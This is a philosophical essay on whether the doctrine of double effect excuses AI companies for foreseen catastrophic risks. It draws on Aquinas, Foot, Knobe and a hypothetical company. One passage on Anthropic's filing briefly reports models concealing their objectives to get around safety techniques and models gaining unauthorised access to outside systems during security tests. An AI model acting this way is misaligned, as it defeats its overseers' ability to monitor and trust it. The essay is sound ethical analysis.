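# Double effect and foreseen side-effect harms in commercial AI development

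## The doctrine of double effect and the question about AI companies

The doctrine of double effect holds that a harm may be permissible as a foreseen side effect of a good end when it would not be permissible as a means to that end. Catholic theologians developed it, largely to explain when a person may do something that will cause a death, and secular philosophers have since taken it up in debates about war, medicine and self-defence. An agent intends a harm when they aim at it, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. A foreseen side effect is a result that the agent expects, or thinks may happen, but that plays no part in achieving their purpose.

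Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are a hard case for the doctrine. If a company foresees that its work might cause a catastrophe but does not intend one, does a weaker moral standard apply to it than to someone who intends harm?

At least one company has put such foresight in writing. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026 and told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages, and quotes a letter in which the founders say that avoiding AI's dangers was a large part of their reason for starting the company. Any company that sells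 shares must disclose its risks, and a long list protects the seller, so the page count is poor evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is. But nobody who worked on the filing could later claim that they had not considered the possibility.

### Aquinas on self-defence

Thomas Aquinas is usually credited with introducing the doctrine, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*. In the thirteenth century he asked whether a man may lawfully kill someone who attacks him. Augustine had thought not, because he believed private self-defence always came from excessive self-love. Aquinas disagreed in *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense* (available in English from CCEL, an online library of Christian texts). He argued that one act can have two effects, only one of them intended, and that the intended effect determines the act's moral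 character. A man who strikes back to save his life intends to stay alive, and if the attacker dies, that death is unintended.

This permission has limits. The force must suit the end, so a man who uses more violence than he needs acts unlawfully even if he means only to defend himself. A private person also may not aim at the attacker's death. Aquinas reserves that for people with public authority, such as soldiers in battle, who must act for the common good and without private spite. He also does not treat lack of intention as a complete defence. In the next article, on killing by chance, he applies this to lawful occupations, which makes it directly relevant to commerce. Someone whose lawful work causes a death is not guilty if he took due care, but can be guilty of murder if he was careless.

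Scholars dispute whether Aquinas had the modern doctrine in mind. *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect* (1949), by the Jesuit theologian Mangan, traces the disagreement to the Latin verb *intendere*. If the verb covers only the ultimate end of an act, Aquinas was merely forbidding people to kill for the sake of killing, and a defender could still choose the attacker's death as a means of staying alive. Vicente Alonso had argued for roughly that reading in a 1937 dissertation. Mangan's best reply is that Aquinas, in the same passage, allows officials to "intend" a killing for the common good, which is killing as a means, so the verb must cover means as well as ends. This is a good reply, though Mangan concedes that Aquinas ties intention to the ultimate end in another work. The dispute does not affect later versions of the doctrine, which all treat a chosen means as intended.

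### The four conditions and the two bombers

Mangan also gave the doctrine its most familiar modern statement. In plain words, a person may do something that will have a good effect and a bad effect if four things are true together:

1. The act, taken by itself, is good or at least morally neutral.
2. The person intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not what brings the good effect about.
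4. The reason for accepting the bad effect is serious enough to match it.

The last of these is the proportionality condition. Many recent writers add a minimisation condition, which requires the agent to reduce the harm and prefer less harmful alternatives, accepting some sacrifice to do so.

Mangan illustrates the idea with Eleazar, a fighter in the First Book of Maccabees. Eleazar saw an elephant that he took to be carrying the enemy king, went under it and stabbed it, knowing that it would fall on him. His death did not help bring the elephant down, and his plan would have worked just as well if he had rolled clear.

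Philosophers today usually explain the doctrine with two bomber pilots. *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (McMahan, 1994) describes the example. The terror bomber bombs an enemy city so that the government, fearing more slaughter, will surrender. The tactical bomber attacks a military facility and foresees that some civilians will die. Even if both raids kill the same number of civilians and both pilots are equally sure of the deaths, most people judge that the terror bomber acts wrongly and that the tactical bomber may act permissibly.

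Mangan's conditions explain the difference. The terror bomber fails the third because he uses the deaths to frighten the government into surrender. If the city were empty, his raid would be pointless. The tactical bomber needs only to destroy the facility, and would be glad to find the area around it empty. He must still meet the fourth condition, and destroying a minor fuel depot would not justify destroying a crowded district. Critics have asked whether even the terror bomber needs the civilians to die, since it would serve him as well if they only seemed dead until the surrender. This is one form of the closeness problem, the difficulty of saying when a harm is so close to the chosen means that it must count as intended. The philosopher Warren Quinn tried to avoid this problem by asking whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something because their involvement serves the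 agent's purpose.

An AI company looks more like the tactical bomber, because its products would sell just as well, and presumably better, if nobody died. But the tactical bomber's defence assumes that the war is worth fighting, and a company has to show that its own goal is comparably important.

Mangan called the conditions a guide to prudent judgement and did not expect them to work mechanically. He warned that untrained people could easily misuse them. He also admitted that moralists who apply them to identical cases frequently reach opposite conclusions, which is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to grade companies with them.

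### An absolute ban or a stronger presumption

Defenders of the doctrine disagree about how bad it is to fail the test. In *War and Murder*, Anscombe (1961) holds that deliberately killing an innocent person, whether as an end or as a means, is murder and is never permissible. She thought this absolute ban could not survive without double effect. Suppose an innocent man will die unless a woman does something wicked. If she is as responsible for the deaths she foresees as for the acts she performs, refusing makes her his murderer. She can then only weigh one evil against the other, so the ban is no longer absolute. Double effect preserves the ban because the man's death is neither her aim nor her chosen means, so her refusal is not murder.

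Anscombe was just as severe on people who abused the doctrine. She complained that, from the seventeenth century onwards, some theologians had treated an intention as an inner act that a person can produce at will, so that a deed became lawful if he made a little speech to himself about what he meant to be doing. One of her examples is the teaching that a servant may hold the ladder for his criminal master if he is only trying to keep his job. She insisted that people intend the means they take, whatever they tell themselves. By the same reasoning, if a company's plan did rely on people's deaths as a means, a mission statement sincerely declaring a benevolent purpose would not turn those deaths into side effects.

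Other defenders hold a milder version of the doctrine. McMahan states it as a presumption against harming the innocent that can be overridden, but that is stronger when the agent intends the harm than when the agent only foresees the same amount of harm. Woollard similarly writes, in *Double effect, doing and allowing, and the relaxed nonconsequentialist*, that some benefits would justify a harm that one merely foresees but not the same harm if one strictly intended it. She gives the example of a runaway trolley. Most people think that saving five lives justifies switching the trolley to a side track where it will kill one person, but does not justify pushing a large man off a bridge to stop it.

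If the deaths an AI company risks are side effects, both versions require weighing them against the benefits under the proportionality condition before permitting the plan. The versions differ if the deaths are part of the company's means. The absolutist version would then forbid the plan, whatever its medical benefits. The milder version might permit it if the benefit were large enough, though the benefit would have to be larger than what would justify the same deaths as a side effect.

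### Three misreadings

The mistake most tempting to a company is to assume that a harm is permitted because it is unintended. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this first among three common misinterpretations and answers it with a medical case. Defenders of double effect have often said that a doctor may give a dying patient morphine to relieve pain while foreseeing that it will hasten death. But a doctor may not treat the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose, even though the death would be equally unintended.

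Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, recalls a real case in which merchants sold cooking oil they knew to be poisonous and innocent people died. She compares the merchants with imaginary gravediggers, short of work, who pass on the same oil to create demand for graves. The gravediggers intend the deaths, whereas the merchants could truthfully say that killing anyone was no part of their plan, since they would have done at least as well if their customers had lived. Foot observes that the merchants would still count as murderers, both morally and legally, and that a supporter of double effect can consistently agree. Earning a living is too small an end to justify killing people, whether one intends the deaths or only foresees them.

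A company whose only defence was "we never wanted this" would be in the same position as the merchants. But the merchants knew that the oil was poisonous, whereas an AI developer can say that it foresees only a chance of disaster. It can also point to benefits beyond its own income, while the merchants had only their income to weigh against the deaths. Both replies deserve an answer, but they depend on probability and benefit, not on the absence of a wish to kill.

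Another misreading is to confuse the distinction between intending and foreseeing harm with the distinction between doing and allowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* includes cases that show the difference. A driver who hits one person while trying to avoid a larger group kills without intending a death. Someone who lets a child drown in order to inherit a fortune intends the death but does not do the killing. So if a company releases a lethal system without intending the resulting deaths, it does not follow that the company merely allowed them.

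The doctrine can also accept that intending harm is sometimes permissible. Surgeons amputate limbs to save lives, and a dentist may probe a tooth to find out where it hurts. They cause harm as a means and regret it, but they do nothing wrong. Regret is no test of intention either, since a terror bomber could grieve over every civilian he kills and still need their deaths to achieve his aim. Similarly, an AI executive's sorrow or anxiety may be to the executive's credit, but it doesn't settle whether the harm is a means or a side effect, or whether anything justifies it.

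### The example company

In a hypothetical case, a company is about to train and release an AI system that it expects to bring in revenue and yield medical benefits. Its own staff estimate a 1% chance that training and releasing the system will kill 800 million people. Nobody at the company wants those deaths.

The staff estimate a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe that would kill 800 million people, roughly a tenth of humanity, and a 99 per cent chance that it does not happen. The statistically expected death toll is therefore 8 million, although the staff do not predict that 8 million people will die.

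The closest parallel to this case in recent writing on AI is a thought experiment in Häggström (2025), *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. A taxi driver reaches a bridge as it begins to lift and offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver with the head of an AI company deciding whether to release a new model, and notes three differences. The driver's odds are known, while no reliable estimate exists for a new AI model. The AI case puts far more at stake on both sides. Only the driver asks the people he would put at risk. In Häggström's view, these differences strengthen the duty of restraint. The point about stakes is the weakest of the three, because a defender of the example company will reply that cures for disease are worth much more than five minutes.

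Some thoughtful people would accept this gamble or a similar one. Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson does not consider a risk of human extinction below 2% a good enough reason to halt AI development, because AI might help to avert other threats to humanity. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately, because the risks accumulate. If each release carried an independent 1% risk of catastrophe, about 70 releases would make at least one catastrophe more likely than not. The example company is considering only one release, which is the most favourable way to frame its choice.

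Neither argument depends on whether the developer intends the deaths. We can see what difference intention could make by comparing the example company with a group that seeks the same benefits and creates the same 1% chance of 800 million deaths, but does so because the deaths would serve its plan.

One possible answer is that the constraint against causing a catastrophe is weaker when the catastrophe is foreseen but not intended. Benefits that would never justify the group's actions could then justify the example company's, and the company would do nothing wrong if its medical benefits were large enough.

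A rival answer is that the group and the company are equally constrained. Some critics of double effect, including the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, hold that an agent's intentions can show what is wrong with its reasoning without making an otherwise permissible act impermissible. On this view, the group may well be more wicked than the company, but if the odds, deaths and benefits are the same, then either both are permitted to act or neither is.

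The remaining answer is that the constraint is weaker but a risk of this size still violates it. On this view, the company needs less justification than the group does but lacks even that, either because the benefits are too small or because the company could have pursued them more safely. A believer in double effect can condemn Foot's merchants on the same grounds without giving up the distinction between what people intend and what they foresee. Whether the example company can be condemned in this way depends partly on facts that the example doesn't specify, such as how many lives its medicine would save and what precautions it has turned down.

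## Finding out what a company intends and what it foresees

Double effect distinguishes harms an agent intends from harms the agent only foresees. For a bomber pilot, intention and foresight are facts about one person's mind. A company has no mind in the ordinary sense, and its directors, managers and researchers may want and expect different things. Anyone who applies the doctrine to the example company must first say whose aims and expectations count.

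### How a company can have intentions

The philosopher Peter French argued in the 1970s and 1980s that a company can have intentions of its own. He located them in its corporate internal decision structure, which consists of a chart of who is responsible for what and a set of rules for telling when someone's decision counts as the company's. Suppose three directors vote under these rules to build a factory, each for a different reason, such as making a profit or pleasing a minister. The company then intends to build the factory. As Bomann-Larsen explains in *Reconstructing the principle of double effect*, French also held that a company's reasons for acting are not simply the sum of its members' reasons. He concluded that companies are moral persons.

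Some of these structures are elaborate, including Anthropic's. According to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects and its stated purpose of responsibly developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake will generally choose a majority of the board. The co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes, through a company of their own, on matters that go to shareholders generally. On French's account, someone who wants to know what Anthropic intends should look at what these bodies decide, not only at what its chief executive hopes.

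Critics object that only beings with minds can intend anything, and that companies often don't make decisions the way their organization charts suggest. The second objection matters more in practice. If a chief executive settles a release date over dinner and the board approves it a week later without discussion, the minutes will include the board's reasons but not the ones that led to the choice of date. So an investigator has to find out how the company actually made the decision.

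Richard De George, another philosopher, denied that companies are persons. He saw them as creations of law that people use for human ends. But he thought we could still judge their actions morally, as we judge those of mobs, families and countries. Bomann-Larsen adds that we often excuse a soldier who breaks the rules of war in the heat of battle, but would never excuse a whole army for doing so.

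De George's reply is enough to justify blaming a company for what it does, but not to apply double effect, because we cannot tell from an army's outward conduct which deaths were part of its plan. Bomann-Larsen therefore looks inside the company, without accepting French's claim about personhood. A company adopts objectives and chooses means to reach them, which together she calls the agent's project. Any result outside the project is a side effect. Because the word "intention" causes so much trouble, she prefers to ask whether a company pursues legitimate objectives by legitimate means.

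Her proposal suits AI companies because it relies on evidence they produce, such as budgets, strategy papers and release decisions. These are usually better evidence than a mission statement, which a company writes partly for outsiders. For instance, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and reports the company's claim that it will lose to rivals if it fails at this. If he is right, self-improving AI is one of Anthropic's chosen means, but it would not follow that Anthropic intends the dangers it might bring.

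The same approach can show whether the example company really aims at the medical benefits it advertises. Suppose the board would go ahead for the revenue even without the cures, but would cancel if there were no revenue. In that case revenue is its objective and the cures are a welcome side effect, so the company fails Mangan's second condition, which requires an agent to intend the good effect.

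### Intention and motive

A motive is the reason someone wants an objective. Two AI companies might test their models for dangerous abilities with the same intention but different motives. The founders of one might fear a catastrophe, while the customers of the other insist on the tests.

Bomann-Larsen thinks a company's performance probably matters more than its motives, but motives affect how long good performance lasts. A company that behaves responsibly because it is profitable may stop when it no longer is. Motives therefore help predict what a company will do next, but they don't turn a side effect into a means. Foot's oil merchants acted out of greed, but their customers' deaths were still not part of their plan.

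What a company does to prevent a harm is also evidence of what it intends. Expensive precautions are good evidence that it wants to avoid the harm, though a lack of precautions may show only that it doesn't care. Bomann-Larsen takes from Michael Walzer, who writes on the ethics of war, the idea that an agent needs a double intention: to achieve the good and to reduce the foreseeable evil as far as possible. She adds that agents can prove they do not intend a harm only by trying to reduce it and accepting the sacrifice this requires. This is too strong, because we can tell that the merchants didn't need anyone to die, even though they were callous and did nothing to make their oil safer.

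### Foreseen harm, foreseeable harm and the duty to find out

A harm is foreseeable if the company could have known about it, whether or not it did foresee it. If companies were responsible only for the harms they foresaw, a company could avoid responsibility by not asking questions. To prevent this, Bomann-Larsen holds companies responsible for foreseeable harms and gives them a duty to try to find out about them.

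She limits the duty to what is reasonably foreseeable. If a plane crashes into a factory and the wreck pollutes the area, the owner perhaps ought to help with the damage afterwards. But nobody could fairly demand that the owner plan for the crash as carefully as for the factory's ordinary pollution. Arms makers, by contrast, can easily foresee that criminals and aggressors will misuse some of their weapons.

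How hard a company must look should depend on how bad the harm could be and how burdensome the inquiry would be. The example company is risking 800 million deaths, so it could not reasonably object to several more months of testing. Anthropic has endorsed a version of this duty for its industry. A policy framework it published in June (Anthropic, 2026) would require developers of the most capable models to test them for a defined set of catastrophic risks, show how they had reduced those risks, publish the results and answer to a government agency. Anthropic could not now argue that such testing is too much to ask, although proposing the rule does not show that the company follows it.

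Testing may also become less informative. According to Nolan, Anthropic has warned investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that the company's ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". (An aligned model reliably does what its developers intend.) Anthropic's models also do a growing share of its research, including safety research. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that the company also warns that AI systems may come to work too fast for human reviewers to monitor.

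If a company foresees that it is losing the ability to detect a danger and carries on regardless, it cannot later excuse a disaster by saying that it didn't detect the danger. A driver who speeds up as the fog thickens likewise cannot excuse a collision by saying that he didn't see the other car.

### When employees know and the board does not

Suppose the example company's staff put their 1% estimate in a memo and the directors never see it. Whether the company foresaw the catastrophe depends on where the memo went. If it reached a head of safety with the power to delay the release, French's approach suggests that the company did foresee the catastrophe, because the information reached someone whose job was to act on it. If a junior engineer wrote the memo and a manager deleted it, it would be more accurate to say that the company could and should have foreseen the catastrophe.

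For Bomann-Larsen the difference matters less, since the company is responsible in both cases. The directors could have learned the estimate by asking their own staff. Their ignorance might reduce their personal blame, especially if someone deceived them, but it doesn't help the company's defence under double effect, which requires a serious enough reason for accepting the harm. A board that never considered the harm had no reason for accepting it, even if a good enough reason happened to exist.

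A company with thousands of employees will probably have someone who predicts almost any disaster, so one person's worry does not mean the company foresaw it. Whether the company did depends partly on whether that person had relevant expertise, whether assessing the danger was part of the job, and whether colleagues agreed.

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over what he saw as irresponsible AI development. He had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his public post, in which he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that executives who sound measured in the press express fear in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied that Coxon was correct.

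Hubinger's reply is the stronger evidence, because studying this danger is his job. Coxon's claim about executives is second-hand and names nobody, but he doesn't seem to have made it out of a grudge. eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he also called Anthropic by far the more responsible of his two employers and said he did not believe it was currently cutting corners on safety. Both men wrote in public, so Anthropic's directors would find it hard to claim now that nobody had told them.

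### The Knobe effect

Disapproval of a company can distort a judgement about what it intended. The best-known evidence comes from *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003), in which Knobe questioned 78 people in a Manhattan park. Each read one of two stories, assigned at random.

In the harm story, a company's vice-president tells the chairman of the board that a new program will increase profits but will also harm the environment. The chairman replies, "I don't care at all about harming the environment." He says he just wants to make as much profit as he can, and tells the vice-president to start the program. They start it, and the environment is harmed. The help story is the same except that the program will help the environment, and the chairman says he doesn't care at all about helping it. They start the program, and the environment benefits.

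In Knobe's harm story, 82% of participants said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. In the help story, 77% said he had not helped it intentionally. The chairman's goal and his indifference are the same in both stories, so they can't explain the difference.

Knobe then tried a military version on 42 people. A lieutenant who cares only about capturing a hill sends a squad to the top. In one story, this moves the soldiers into the enemy's line of fire and some of them die, and 77% said he put them there intentionally. In the other, it takes them out of the line of fire, and 70% said he did not move them out of it intentionally. Across both experiments, people gave the agent an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame when the side effect was bad and 1.4 for praise when it was good. The more praise or blame they gave, the more likely they were to call the side effect intentional.

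Knobe credits the philosopher Gilbert Harman with observing in 1976 that people's attitude to a side effect can influence whether they think someone produced it intentionally. In 1997, Knobe and the psychologist Bertram Malle had argued that people call an effect intentional only when the agent was trying to bring it about, but Knobe changed his mind because of the park experiments.

Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler report in *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?* that other researchers have since found the same pattern with different stories, languages and groups of people. One study used 16 cases. The finding is fairly secure, but researchers disagree about what explains it. Knobe thinks that moral considerations are part of how people apply the concept of intentional action. *Explaining the Knobe effect* questions whether the goodness or badness of a side effect generally influences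 people in this way. Others suggest that people blame the chairman first and that the blame biases their view of his intentions.

Fred Adams and Annie Steadman proposed that people say the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, without literally believing it, because denying it would sound like excusing him. In 2021 Matthew Lindauer and Nicholas Southwood seemed to confirm this. They gave people the option of saying that the chairman harmed the environment knowingly but not intentionally, and deserved blame, and people tended to agree.

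Sytsma and his colleagues suspected that these people were agreeing with the part about blame. They asked 67 people to rank four statements, which covered every combination of intention and responsibility. About 52% ranked first the statement that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally and deserved blame. Only 21% ranked first the statement that he deserved blame but had not acted intentionally. Since both statements condemn him, a wish to condemn cannot explain the preference. In a second study, of 250 people, the average ratings pointed the same way, but the difference was not statistically significant. Adams and Steadman's explanation now looks unlikely, but these small online samples are not enough to rule it out.

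Someone can judge an AI company without settling this dispute. On all of these explanations, people call a harm intentional partly because they condemn it. If they then condemn the company more harshly because the harm was "intentional", they count their disapproval twice. They can avoid this by writing down the company's objective and chosen means before deciding whether it acted wrongly, however much weight intention deserves in that decision.

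This test gives the same answer in both of Knobe's stories about the chairman. His program would have made just as much money if the environment had stayed unchanged, so the harm in one story and the benefit in the other are both side effects. The 82% who said he harmed the environment intentionally may still have used the word correctly, since some philosophers, including Michael Bratman, accept that a person can bring about a side effect intentionally. But the doctrine of double effect depends on what an agent aims at, and one can say that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally without thinking that he aimed to harm it.

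### What AI companies have said they foresee

The leaders of several AI companies have said publicly that AI might cause a catastrophe. It is harder to establish how likely they think one is, and whether their companies considered the risk before making particular decisions.

In May 2023 the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, none of whom can now claim to have learned of the danger later. But the statement gives no probability and mentions no company's products, so a signatory could have been thinking mainly of his competitors.

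In July 2023 Amodei told Fortune (2023) that things would probably go really well, but that there was a risk, "maybe 10% or 20%", that they would go wrong. By September 2025 he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports that Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds advanced models, has put the risk that AI destroys the world as high as 20%, and that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has called the underlying risk "pretty high". But Pichai is optimistic, because he expects humanity to rally as the danger grows. Altman declined to give a number in July 2026 but did not rule out the worst case, according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026).

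These figures are hard to compare with the example company's 1%. "Really, really badly" could cover outcomes other than extinction, though journalists often present the figures as probabilities of extinction. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The figures also concern AI as a whole, whereas the 1% is the risk from training and releasing one system. Amodei could consistently believe that AI carries a 25% risk and that Anthropic's own work reduces it. Showing that he foresees a catastrophe as a side effect of Anthropic's work would require his estimate of the risk that Anthropic adds.

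Yann LeCun, the AI scientist who founded AMI Labs, calls any such estimate a wild guess. He may be right, but even a wild guess shows that the person making it thinks the outcome is possible, which is all the definition of a foreseen side effect requires. A more serious worry is that executives exaggerate the risk, since a product that might end the world also sounds powerful. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people read Hubinger's post as either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Amodei gave similar odds three years earlier, so the share sale can't be the whole explanation, although young companies also have investors to impress.

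In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he also describes how a catastrophe could happen. He argues that an AI system could plausibly be intelligent, coherent, able to act on its own and hard to control, a combination he calls "a recipe for existential danger". City AM's *Anthropic chief* quotes the passage, along with his view that "our odds are good" if people act decisively and carefully. His account is better evidence of foresight than a percentage, because someone who can describe how a disaster could happen knows what to look for. It is still one man's view, though he is both chief executive and a director.

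Safety frameworks are better evidence of what the companies themselves foresee. Anthropic's responsible scaling policy sets out when the company should slow development or strengthen its safeguards. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that a spokesperson cited the policy in response to Coxon's resignation. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are similar documents. A company that adopts such a policy has made the danger part of its own decision procedure, which is where French said to look. But a framework doesn't show that a company thinks catastrophe is likely, just as a fire plan doesn't show that a hospital expects a fire. It also doesn't show that the company will follow the plan, and companies can rewrite these policies, including their promises about pausing.

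In the filing for its share sale, Anthropic writes that "concerns have been raised" inside and outside the organisation about existential risk, which it says arises if developers build and run advanced systems without appropriate safeguards. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the sentence in full. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. He has a point, since the wording lets the company report the concern without saying that it shares it.

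Elsewhere in the filing, Anthropic is more direct, conceding that its safeguards against misuse "are incomplete". It warns that its models' abilities may advance faster than its safety measures, and that the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. It also says that its most capable models have already shown abilities that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. According to Mills, Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests, though it found no evidence that they were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight.

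The statements about what has already happened deserve the most weight. Lawyers can list almost any misfortune as a possible risk, but a company has little reason to invent an embarrassing incident. These admissions show that Anthropic knows of specific ways in which its models could cause serious harm and its precautions could fail, though not that it expects anything like 800 million deaths.

No comparable filing exists for OpenAI, which ruled out selling shares to the public in 2026, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). This difference in disclosure doesn't show that OpenAI foresees less or that Anthropic is guiltier. Because Anthropic's disclosures are now public, the directors of any rival building similar systems can reasonably foresee these dangers, even if they had never thought about them before.

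## Telling a means from a side effect

Someone who knows what a company wants and what it expects still has to sort the expected harms into means and side effects. A simple test is to ask whether the plan would fail, or lose its point, if the harm did not occur. If so, the harm is a means, and the agent intends it. If the plan would work just as well without the harm, it is a side effect. The test separates the two bombers because only the terror bomber's raid would be pointless if nobody died.

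The answer, however, depends on what else we imagine changing along with the harm. Bennett (1981), in *Morality and Consequences*, asks whether each pilot would have been less likely to fly if he had believed that no civilians would die. If we change only that belief, the answer is no for both pilots, because the terror bomber still believes, oddly, that his raid will break the enemy's morale. If we also change every belief causally connected with the deaths, the answer may be yes for both. The tactical bomber thinks he cannot destroy the factory without killing its neighbours, so if he believed that nobody would die, he would infer that the factory would survive.

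Bennett's solution is to have both pilots suppose that nobody dies, and otherwise to change only their beliefs about what the deaths would lead to. The terror bomber then expects morale to hold, so he stays at home. The tactical bomber still flies, because the factory's destruction would not result from the deaths and he can still expect to achieve it.

Fatal car crashes are a side effect of selling cars, because the crashes don't help sell them. But a carmaker could make the same mistake as the tactical bomber who expects to miss. It knows it can't sell a million cars without some fatal crashes, so it might say that without crashes there would be no sales.

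It also helps to ask what the agent would do if the harm did not occur. Foot imagines the driver of a runaway tram who steers towards one man to avoid hitting five. If the man saves himself by clinging to the tunnel wall, the driver does not then try to kill him. But a judge who frames an innocent man to calm a mob needs him dead, and must find another way to kill him if he cannot be hanged. Bennett agrees that the terror bomber would have reason to drop a second bomb on a survivor, though he doubts that this makes the bomber morally worse. As a clue to intention, the question is especially useful with companies, because outsiders can sometimes see what a company does when a harm it profits from starts to shrink.

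### When nobody needs anyone to die

Bennett then uses his test against the doctrine. The terror bomber needs the civilians' bodies to be "inoperative" only long enough for the enemy to believe they are dead and surrender. If they came back to life after the war, his plan would still have worked. So, according to the test, he intends only a temporary condition and merely foresees that it will be permanent. Similarly, an arsonist intends his building to be in ashes only until the insurance company pays. Bennett regards these results as absurd, and is inclined to conclude that no clear account of what people intend as a means will give the answers we think are true.

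In Foot's example, a party of cave explorers lets a fat man lead the way out, and he gets stuck in the exit while floodwater rises behind him. The others have a stick of dynamite. They could use it and then claim that they didn't want to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces", or only to blast him out of the cave. Foot thinks defenders of double effect would rightly reject this excuse but would have considerable difficulty explaining where to draw the line.

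These excuses rely on what McMahan calls the narrow conception of an intended means. On this view, an agent intends as a means only what they believe is minimally necessary for their end, under the description that makes it useful to them. The terror bomber needs only apparent deaths, so he intends only apparent deaths. McMahan warns that this would make the doctrine "limitlessly permissive", because people very rarely need someone's actual death, as opposed to something that comes with it. Even Foot's gravediggers, who gave away poisoned oil to drum up business, could say they wanted only orders for graves. *Plans and their Accomplishment* describes a hired killer told to sneak into a zoo and kill the first mammal he sees, which turns out to be the zookeeper. At his trial he argues that he intended to kill a mammal, not a human being.

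We can reject some of these excuses by asking how the agent planned to get what he says he wanted. The terror bomber wanted the civilians to look dead, and he achieved this by killing them. Delaney (2008), in *Terror, Targeting and Double Effect*, observes that he might have tried holograms or mind-altering drugs, but chose killing. Fitzpatrick (2006), in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"*, adds that it makes no difference if the bomber would have been just as happy for his bombs to miraculously knock everyone out. He had no knock-out bombs, so he used lethal ones. His indifference shows only that he did not want the deaths for their own sake.

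But as Fitzpatrick concedes, the bomber has a better reply. He can say that he intended the bombs to hit people hard enough to make them look dead, not to kill them. The explorers can say something similar from the start: they blew the man up to clear the exit, and his death did nothing further for them. To reject their excuse, a defender of the doctrine has to say that the blast and the death are too closely connected for anyone to intend one without the other.

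### What counts as too close

In *So Close, Yet So Far* (2013), Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless concluded that the proposed definitions of closeness all fall short. A good definition has to imply that the terror bomber and the explorers acted wrongly without implying the same of the tactical bomber, and each of the main candidates has trouble doing this.

One candidate is identity, or something close to it. The legal philosopher Charles Fried wrote that crushing a man or blowing him to atoms "just *are* harming him", so nobody can intend either without intending the harm. Bennett replies that people can intend an act under one description and not under another. A man who pulls a trigger may kill his wife without intending to, even if pulling the trigger and killing her were a single act. Fried's defenders could answer that this man presumably didn't know what would happen, whereas the explorers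 know what dynamite does. But that doesn't distinguish the explorers from the tactical bomber, who also knows what his bombs will do. On the theory of action Bennett is discussing, doing one thing by doing another is a single act. The tactical bomber kills the neighbours by dropping his bombs, so dropping them is killing the neighbours, and by the identity test he would be as guilty as the explorers.

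Fitzpatrick proposes that a harm is too close to the intended means when the means constitutes the harm rather than merely causing it. Someone who diverts a runaway trolley causes the death of a man on the side track, but the trolley's change of course isn't itself his death, so we can say that the agent aimed only at the change of course. By contrast, a man's being blown to bits is what his being killed consists of. The proposal gives the right answer about the explorers, though Fitzpatrick admits that some cases will remain unclear.

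*The Doctrine of Double Effect* (Delaney 2015) describes an awkward case for Fitzpatrick's test, devised independently by Mark Johnston and David Lewis. The enemy's commanders are in a war room where their screens show only that a huge bomb has gone off over one of their cities. They surrender because of the blast, and would have done so even if it had killed no one. The pilot needs only the explosion, which causes the deaths but does not seem to constitute them, so under Fitzpatrick's test they are apparently a side effect. Yet most people would say that the pilot is much more like the terror bomber than the tactical bomber. Delaney adds a case of his own, in which a Navy SEAL must shoot out a switch directly behind a hostage's heart. In the dark, he listens for the heartbeat and fires through the heart. It is hard to say whether sending a bullet through someone's heart causes a killing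 or constitutes one.

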